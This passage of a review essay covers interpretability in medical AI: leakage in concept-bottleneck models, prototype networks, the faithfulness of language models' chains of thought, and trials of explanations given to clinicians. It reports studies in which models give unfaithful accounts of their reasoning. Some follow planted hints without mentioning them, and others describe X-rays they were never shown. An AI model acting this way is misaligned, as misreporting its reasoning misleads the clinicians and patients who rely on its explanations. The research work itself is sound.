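Here *H* is uncertainty in bits, *y* is the diagnosis, *c* is the list of yes-or-no findings and *ĉ* is the list of exact scores. If half of the patients with spurs have severe disease, a "yes" for spurs leaves one bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. If the second decimal place of the score removed that uncertainty, the leakage would be one bit.

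In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem using findings that should have been useless. They trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits, so the correct answer was always no. A second network, given only these two scores, distinguished odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The scores varied with how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and the second network used that variation to identify the digit.

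Leakage gets worse when the list of findings is incomplete. In another experiment, a case was positive if it had at least two of three independent features, but Mahinpei and colleagues labelled only two of them. Cases with both labelled features are always positive, cases with neither are always negative, and cases with exactly one are positive half the time, depending on the third feature. If one positive and one negative case are picked at random, there is a one-in-four chance that both have exactly one labelled feature, and then the labels can only rank them by chance. The best possible AUC from yes-or-no answers about the two labelled features is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third feature. Adding an extra unlabelled unit for the missing feature did not stop the leakage.

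Limiting the scores to yes or no reduces the problem, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no answers can together reveal a surprising amount about an image. Some newer models instead represent each finding with a list of numbers to improve accuracy. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), these representations tend to leak more information.

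Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separately measure two kinds of leakage, in which a finding's score contains extra information about the diagnosis or about other findings. Leakage between findings can interfere with corrections. If the spur score also reflects joint-space width, a radiologist who changes the score will unintentionally change the joint-space information that the second network receives. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) adds that a leaking score is no longer the probability that the finding is present, so a clinician can't read 0.92 as a 92% chance of bone spurs.

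*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage, because lists of findings are usually incomplete and a model without leakage can't use anything they omit. The paper defends "benign" leakage, which raises accuracy without preventing corrections from working, and proposes training models to stay accurate when a user supplies all the correct findings.

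That would protect a radiologist's ability to make corrections, but the findings still wouldn't fully explain the diagnosis. The grade could depend partly on an unnamed feature, which could be a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a general weakness of deep networks. A radiologist using the model would still need to know that the grade might not depend only on the ten findings.

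### In what respect two cases are alike

Instead of naming findings, a prototype network compares the patient's image with parts of earlier images. Rudin describes a design by Chen, Li and colleagues, first used to identify birds. During training, the network selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a typical blue jay. For a new image, it computes how similar some part of the image is to each prototype and adds up the results:

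score for a category = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ

where *s*ₖ is the similarity to prototype *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. The user sees the matching parts side by side. Rudin stresses that these comparisons are the network's actual computation, and she reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses how Barnett and colleagues adapted the idea to mammograms (breast X-rays) in 2021. Their network estimates whether a lump is cancerous by comparing its edge with prototypical edges. Radiologists marked the edges on some of the training images, and the training penalised the network for relying on other parts of the picture. The network's AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote considers this close, but given pairs of one patient with cancer and one without, the network ranked about 16 in 100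 pairs wrongly and the radiologists about 9.

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" doesn't specify how the two are alike. Suppose a network rates each lump on how spiky its edge is and how bright it is, and the patient's lump has the values 4 and 3. One prototype, with values 4 and 0, has the same spikiness but differs by 3 in brightness. Another, with values 1 and 3, has the same brightness but differs by 3 in spikiness. Both are the same distance from the patient's lump, so they get the same similarity score. A radiologist shown either pair would probably compare the edges, even though the lumps in the second pair match only in brightness.

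Real networks compare far more than two quantities, and most of those quantities have no names. Barnett and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by directing the network to the edges, but the image of an edge also has brightness, texture and perhaps detector grain. To find out which of these matters, a researcher has to alter one at a time and recalculate the similarity.

Case retrieval is a related but simpler method. Software finds the earlier patients whose internal network values are closest to the current patient's, then displays their images and confirmed diagnoses. If the software makes its diagnosis by a vote among those confirmed diagnoses, the retrieved cases are the basis for the result. If the network computes its score separately, the cases are a post hoc explanation and may not have influenced the score.

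Retrieved cases can be informative even when nobody knows why the network matched them. If biopsies found cancer in seven of the ten closest patients, a doctor has some evidence about how often cancer occurs among patients the network groups together. But the network may have used a shortcut, matching all ten mainly because the same machine took their images. Their diagnoses would then be better evidence about that machine's patients than about the woman's lump.

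Grote questions how different a built-in comparison is from a map that developers add to a finished network. Unlike the map, a built-in similarity score helps determine the model's output. But in both cases, a deep network has already converted the pixels into the values that the last step uses. Grote therefore calls these hybrid models only moderately interpretable and reserves "strong" interpretability for models such as decision trees and plain regression.

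### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth is strongest for data with meaningful, named measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. In criminal justice, a model of three short rules using age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five.

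She also gives a theoretical reason. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models will be about equally accurate. If this group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable one. The underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found makes a network's reasons partly arbitrary, but if she is right, it would also let developers choose a model with better reasons.

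Rudin offers this as a plausible theory, and it can fail for a diagnosis built from many weak associations. In the earlier example with 2,500 independent features, each barely separating the sick from the healthy, the full sum had an AUC of 0.96. A readable sum of ten such features would reach only 0.54. Any accurate model of that disease would need a large number of features, unless a deep network first combined them into a few named findings.

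For patient records, the measurements by Caruana and colleagues support Rudin's claim. The table gives the AUC of five kinds of model on both tasks.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

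The last two models combine many decision trees and are hard to read, yet neither clearly beat the additive model with pairs. The table contains no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which puts them roughly level with the additive model. On another pneumonia dataset, networks beat logistic regression by much more, 0.86 to 0.77. A hospital can therefore lose accuracy by choosing too simple a model, even when a more complex but still readable one might have done as well as the network.

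Results for images are less consistent. In the knee study, the sequential and joint bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the end-to-end network, and the sequential one matched it with about a quarter of the training data. For birds, the end-to-end network made fewer mistakes than any of the bottleneck models. One likely reason is that the ten knee findings largely define the grade, whereas a bird's species can depend on details not in the list of attributes.

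The bottleneck models moved ahead of the end-to-end network when the test images differed from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. The attributes were shared between species, so they were less tied to any one background. A test on images like those used in training would not have shown this advantage. The researchers caution that the advantage depends on which findings and which changes are involved.

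More recent methods use large models pretrained on huge collections of images and text, instead of experts, to propose and label the findings. Espinosa Zarlenga observes that the resulting bottleneck models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, citing comparisons published in 2023 and 2024. The approach also needs findings that people can put into words and a pretrained model that recognises them, which can be a problem in specialised fields.

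In two of the 2026 studies of sparse autoencoders, large pretrained networks lost little accuracy at grading prostate cancer, and more at recognising anatomy on CT and MRI scans, when researchers made their internal values easier to read. These results give a rough idea of the loss to expect, but neither study restricted the network to named findings, which might have reduced accuracy more.

Grote thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability should be measured for each task, and doubts that regression or a decision tree could replace the best networks for reading images. Where the two do conflict, he would prefer a model that people understand and that performs steadily across hospitals to one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. She suggests that organisations introducing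 one should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that a hospital could see how much accuracy it would gain by accepting a model it can't interpret.

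## Written explanations from language models

A concept bottleneck model can include only the findings its developers listed, but a language model generates text, so it can name any finding and state how it bears on the diagnosis. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it could be given the feverish woman's X-ray and notes. It might write that the right lower lobe shows consolidation with an air bronchogram, that the normal heart size makes heart failure unlikely, and that pneumonia is therefore the best diagnosis. This has the form of a clinician's argument, and a colleague could dispute any part of it.

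A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should do this without further tests.

### Why the text need not describe the computation

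A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates each from the image, the question and the words it has already written:

reasoning = *g*(image, question)

answer = *f*(image, question, reasoning)

The reasoning can influence the answer because it is one of the inputs to *f*. But unlike the last step of a concept bottleneck model, *f* also receives the image and the question directly, so the answer may come from them regardless of the reasoning. If a language model gives its answer before explaining it, the explanation can't have influenced the answer.

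A language model's text explains its diagnosis from an X-ray only if the description in the text comes from the X-ray, the diagnosis depends on that description, and the text includes everything else that affected the diagnosis. Training doesn't guarantee any of this, because a model can learn to write plausible reasons that it doesn't use.

In an example cited by Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues add that these networks do many calculations in parallel, while a written explanation gives only one sequence of steps. They think an explanation can leave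 out some calculations but should include the factors that mattered and relate them correctly.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can cut a chain of thought short and make the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably didn't affect it. If the answer changes as researchers restore more of the text, the restored steps affected the answer.

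Both results can mislead. A model may be able to reach the same answer in several ways, so removing a step that it used may not change the answer. A shortened text may also be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Blacked-out patches cause the same problem in tests of heat maps.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used a version that avoids some of these difficulties. They added a misleading sentence to medical exam questions and collected 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B, a small open model, chose the wrong answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each chain of thought at every fourth sentence, attached the text before the cut to the original question without the misleading sentence, and generated 30 answers. Any remaining tendency towards the wrong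 answer had to come from the reasoning.

The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the text when the misleading sentence was a false clinical claim, and almost three-quarters of the way through when it merely asserted which answer was correct. The reasoning therefore affected the answer, but it would not have shown a reader where the error came from. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not compare these results with ordinary reasoning, in which the answer may also be settled late.

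Companies usually withhold the full reasoning of their leading models, so outsiders can't edit it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro by editing the questions instead. Each model answered 100 medical exam questions and quoted part of the question as the basis for each step of its reasoning. The researchers blacked out one quoted part at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

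This is weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, although Afolabi and colleagues treat it as a likely sign that they were. A doctor with five reasons for a diagnosis would usually keep the diagnosis after losing one of them. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

### Changing one clinical detail

Suppose a model writes "the heart is enlarged" and answers yes when asked whether the heart is enlarged. A researcher can change the sentence to "the heart is normal in size" and see whether the answer becomes no. If it does, the answer depends on the text, or the model may defer to whatever text it receives.

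Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tried to separate these explanations using two small medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B. They ran each model on 1,000 questions about radiology images and used another language model to change one clinical detail in its reasoning. They then supplied the altered text in two ways. One added it to the question as evidence, and the other put it where the model's own reasoning would be and had the model continue from there.

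| Share of answers that followed the altered text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| In place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| In place of its reasoning, finding present or absent | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| In place of its reasoning, left or right side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

These figures are for questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers.

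To measure deference, the researchers removed an instruction to trust the evidence. The share of MedGemma's answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, so about a sixth of the effect came from following that instruction, while LLaVA-Med's share barely moved. MedGemma was also slightly more likely to change its answer when the same text was labelled as a senior radiologist's note rather than a medical student's. LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference between these labels, but it adopted the altered text only 16.0% of the time when the label was "Your own earlier finding".

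Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that both models use their stated reasoning for most of these questions, but LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words and could come close to stating the answer. An answer that changes from yes to no after "enlarged" becomes "normal" may show only that the model doesn't contradict the sentence before it. The model might also have given its original answer without writing any reasoning. The low figures for left and right are a more practical concern, because a doctor who corrects the side in the text can't assume that the answer will change too.

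### Adding a misleading hint

Researchers can also ask a model the same question twice, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer the second time. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out a decisive factor.

In an early test of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. The position of the answer hardly affected the newer models that Afolabi and colleagues tested. But when they added a hint naming a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT-5 chose that answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini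 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 medical questions. One made a false clinical claim in support of a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. They checked what the models wrote on a subset of 1,153 questions.

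| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after a false claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible response did not mention the claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2026, is the newest leading model in these hint studies, and its successors may behave differently. It was the least affected of the three models, but a bare assertion still led it to the wrong answer about half the time. It followed the assertion 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient.

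The two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in their full reasoning in at least 81% of cases. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so a clinician using it sees only the visible response. Linzmayer and Elhadad used another language model to detect answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 78% of these answers when given gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning, but at most 32% when given only the visible response from any model. The researchers wrote its instructions after studying the same data, so it may perform worse on new questions.

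Hospitals can introduce such hints by accident. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff may copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. A model might then repeat the diagnosis and support it with findings from the rest of the record, without disclosing that it based the diagnosis on the old note.

An explanation that mentions a hint isn't necessarily safer. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on 50 pictures of coloured shapes. With a misleading mark on the picture, the model chose the wrong answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the mark. With a misleading sentence added as well, it chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only 6 explanations mentioned neither cue. Most explanations in this second test mentioned the sentence but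 not the mark.

### Removing the image or rewording the question

The tests so far examine whether an answer depends on the text. Researchers can also test whether the text depends on the image by asking the same question with the patient's image, a blank image and another patient's image. If the model describes the same findings each time, the description doesn't come from the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a single answer can't show whether the model used the image, because a model may describe visual evidence convincingly without having used any.

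*Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models described images in detail, including signs of disease, when they had been given no image. One model ranked first on a test of questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays, so the questions must have contained enough clues to the answers. Models scored much lower when the researchers told them to guess without an image.

Developers can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training ten models to decline when the image is missing or doesn't match the question. Before this training, the models treated missing or mismatched images as evidence in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and training run, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. A model trained this way may still misread a real image.

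Rewording a question without changing its meaning tests whether a model's answer depends on the wording. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used language models to generate and check 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays. For example, "Is there a pneumothorax?" became "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" Across nine vision-language models, the rate at which answers flipped between yes and no ranged from 3% to 37%. On the 500 hardest questions, the rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some flips may be reasonable, because doctors also use "collapse" for a lung that has lost volume without any air leak. But if two questions mean the same thing, a model that answers yes to one and no to the other has given at least one wrong answer, and it can write a fluent explanation for each.

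A model can give consistent answers without using the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared two sizes of MedGemma on 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present.

| | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer flipped after rewording | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 19.6% |

The larger model flipped its answers less often, but its answers also depended less on the X-ray. Some agreement between answers for real X-rays and for a blank image is expected, because "no" is the right answer for many X-rays and a natural one for a blank image. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to link some of the smaller model's flips to one internal feature. Limiting that feature cut the model's flip rate by 31%.

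### When reasoning makes the answer worse

Step-by-step reasoning often improves a model's answers in mathematics and science. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for medical images. They tested seven models on five sets of questions, asking for a short answer or for reasoning followed by an answer. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.0% for Gemini-3-Flash, from 58.4% to 57.0% for Grok-4-Fast and from 76.4% to 62.1% for Hulu-Med, a medical model.

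Wu and colleagues suggest that the problem begins when a model describes the image in words. If it writes "no fluid" after missing a faint shadow, the later steps build on that sentence and may make less use of the image. Consistent with this explanation, blurring the images lowered accuracy more when the models reasoned step by step. The researchers also gave four models the location of the relevant region and an expert-level description of the image. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL's accuracy with reasoning rose from 66.2% to 84.5%, matching its accuracy without reasoning (84.4%). Hulu-Med also improved but still did better without reasoning.

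The descriptions may have given away some of the answers, and the two prompts asked for answers in different formats, which could account for part of the original gap. Even so, the results suggest that the text often affects the answer, because a chain of thought would be unlikely to lower accuracy so consistently if the answer were already fixed. If a mistaken description led to the wrong diagnosis, it can be a faithful part of the explanation for that diagnosis.

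### Training on doctors' steps

If the weak point is the step from image to text, developers can train a model on descriptions that doctors have linked to parts of the image. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled about 12,000 brain MRI slices from 64 people with no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. Three doctors drew boxes around the relevant regions, described what they saw and graded it on standard scales. This took about 2,100 hours. The researchers then trained models to write the box coordinates, description, grades and diagnosis, in that order.

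Training on the doctors' steps, rather than on the diagnosis alone, raised the accuracy of ExGra-Med, a medical model, from 49.4% to 60.4%, and that of MedGemma from 45.9% to 59.4%. Models trained on steps written by GPT-4.1 did 4 to 5 percentage points worse than those trained on the doctors' steps. The test slices came from only nine people, so the results could change a good deal with a different group.

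Le-Duc and colleagues also tested how the steps affected one another by giving ExGra-Med the doctors' boxes and descriptions during the test. Correct boxes alone raised its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, while correct boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%. The diagnosis therefore depended heavily on the written description and much less on the boxes, though the doctors' descriptions may have come close to stating the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% when the researchers drew the correct boxes on the image instead of supplying their coordinates as text.

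The model's own boxes were poor, overlapping the doctors' by an average of 25%. A doctor who sees a box beside a sentence may assume the sentence describes what is inside the box, but this training didn't ensure that. An extra training penalty that tied the text more closely to the marked region raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but the researchers consider the problem unsolved.

### A rationale as a set of claims to check

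An explanation that fails these tests can still be useful. The feverish woman's doctor wants to know whether she has pneumonia, not how the software works. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that gets a diagnosis right by matching the case to similar ones in its training data, then justifies the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can use it to verify the diagnosis.

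To check the model's claims, the doctor can look for an air bronchogram on the X-ray, find the patient's temperature in her record, and look up how much each finding should raise the probability of pneumonia. If the claims are true and the doctor knows of nothing important against them, she has a good argument for the diagnosis. It would be just as good if it had come from a student who was guessing. A model can also suggest a rare disease that she hadn't considered, and she can then order a test for it.

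Doctors can best check a written explanation when its claims are specific and they have the evidence and skill to judge them. "An opacity in the right lower lobe" is easier to check than "findings consistent with infection". A family doctor who has only the written result can't check either claim against the image, and one who has an MRI scan may be unable to read it. Patients are usually even less able to check such claims. When Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate language models' answers to 30 patient questions, the doctors saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. Experiments, including a randomised study of radiologists given such explanations, can test whether specialists notice false claims under working conditions.

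Checking each claim also won't show a doctor what the text leaves out. Suppose the model correctly lists the three findings from the earlier example, which raised a patient's chance of pneumonia from 10% to 87%. If it omits a fourth, independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the correct probability is 40%. A model that has followed a mistaken note in the record may produce this kind of one-sided list, in which every statement is true. The doctor has to look for contrary evidence herself, which uses up some of the time the explanation was supposed to save.

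Some diagnoses rest on evidence that nobody can check by eye. A model that predicts sex from a retinal photograph could write a sentence about the blood vessels, and an ophthalmologist could confirm that the vessels look as described without learning whether the prediction is right. Doctors face the same problem when a model finds more in an X-ray than they can see. For the feverish woman, a confirmed white patch supports a probability of only 46–65%. If the software reports 87%, her doctor would need evidence of how often such scores are right.

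## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Researchers often test a diagnostic model by itself, but a doctor who uses one can accept or reject its output. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* suggests that this may be one reason accurate radiology software has not clearly improved patients' outcomes. An explanation would help if it led doctors to accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. But it could also lead them to accept more of both, which would increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

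### What an experiment has to compare

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare how clinicians perform without AI, with the AI's output alone, and with both the output and an explanation. If they skip the output-only condition, they may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the output.

They also have to separate the cases in which the AI is right from those in which it is wrong. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Doctors follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so they diagnose 64 + 10 = 74 patients correctly. An explanation then persuades them to follow it 10 percentage points more often in both kinds of case. They now diagnose 72 + 8 = 80 patients correctly, even though they catch fewer of the model's errors. In general,

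change in accuracy = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *w*

where *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *r* is the rise in agreement with it when it is right, and *w* is the rise when it is wrong. If the model were right only half the time at another hospital, the same explanation would not improve accuracy at all. An explanation that is merely persuasive can therefore look useful in an experiment with an accurate model.

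Some studies can't measure *w*. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice and acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice could impair performance.

Many researchers ask clinicians whether they trust or like an explanation, but clinicians can become more confident without making better decisions. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave doctors a model that recommended insulin doses and explained its recommendations. With the model's help, junior doctors chose doses more accurately and senior doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but both groups reported more confidence.

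### Fifty-one studies of medical images

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-seven of them tested attributions, mostly heat maps. The median study had only 10 clinicians, and 21 studies didn't measure whether explanations changed anyone's diagnosis. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

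The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
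| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The result for diagnostic decisions looks better than it is, because the reviewers accepted comparisons of explained AI with no AI, as well as with unexplained AI. In one of the 23 positive studies, for example, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and amounts to about seven of 875 readings if every surgeon read all 25 scans. The heat maps prompted some surgeons to change their decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

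Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinical practice or something close to it. In one, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians a model that detected COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays and produced Grad-CAM heat maps. The model was very accurate, but Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because the physicians received the predictions and heat maps together, we can't tell whether they would have responded differently to predictions alone. By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a model with explanations made the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound significantly more accurate at three centres.

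Clinicians' own reports are a poor substitute for such measurements. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. Explanations also don't always increase trust. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, included seven imaging studies. Four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive.

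### Deliberately biased models

Ud Din and colleagues' review does not include several of the largest experiments. In one of these, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

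Jabbour and colleagues presented two of the cases without AI to establish the clinicians' usual accuracy (Physician's Weekly, 2023). They added AI predictions to six others, some from a standard model and some from models they had made systematically biased. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone (The Hospitalist).

The explanations gave clinicians a chance to notice the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a summary of the results, Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that accuracy fell by 11.3% when clinicians saw biased predictions, and that explanations did not reduce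 the effect. With the standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4% compared with no AI, but this comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

A heat map that highlights a patient's bones gives someone auditing a classifier useful evidence of a shortcut. A clinician with one patient must also realise that the highlighting is not a minor error in the map, guess that the model is responding to bone density or age, and conclude that its diagnosis may be wrong. DeGrave and colleagues could alter the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays and run the model again, but she can't do the same with the bones.

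Other experiments also suggest that clinicians rarely use image explanations to catch errors. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in heat-map software can't account for the failure. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes and found that the physicians paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

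More detailed explanations can lead clinicians to worse decisions. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses, adding confidence scores and then maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians understood the more detailed versions less well than the simplest one, did not trust them more, and made less accurate diagnoses with them.

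In a smaller study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed an AI 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure in one place as the rate for all predictions and in another as the rate for deliberately wrong ones. The second would be far more worrying, because a high overall rate is appropriate if the AI is usually right.

### Two studies of melanoma

Colour over a patient's bones may be too indirect a warning, but some explanations name the medical findings. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained to detect the signs that dermatologists use to tell melanoma from harmless moles, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. The classifier diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma signs. Its explanation named the signs and outlined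 where each one appeared.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version. In both studies, participants diagnosed images with only the AI's prediction, and later diagnosed the same images with both the prediction and an explanation. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that participants diagnosed correctly.

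| Study | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 2025, 76 dermatologists | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

In the 2024 study, most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction. Explanations added a further 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. But they raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. This increase was not significant, but the margin of error (−1.2 to 10.9 points) doesn't rule out a substantial effect.

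These figures show how agreement can rise with little gain in accuracy. The classifier's balanced accuracy on its test set was 81%. If it was also right in 81% of the experiment's cases, the explanations led clinicians to follow about 1.5 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, but also about 0.9 more wrong ones. The net gain in accuracy would be 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.9 points the researchers measured.

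The clinicians' trust also didn't depend on how certain the classifier was. When they could see its certainty, their average trust score was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Their trust was much higher when they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 across both AI phases, compared with 4.8 when they disagreed.

In the 2025 study, the gain of 2.8 points was significant. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The newer classifier was more accurate (86.5% on its internal test set), so following it more often would help more. It also showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier one also showed low-confidence ones. And participants only had to diagnose the lesion, without also rating their confidence and trust.

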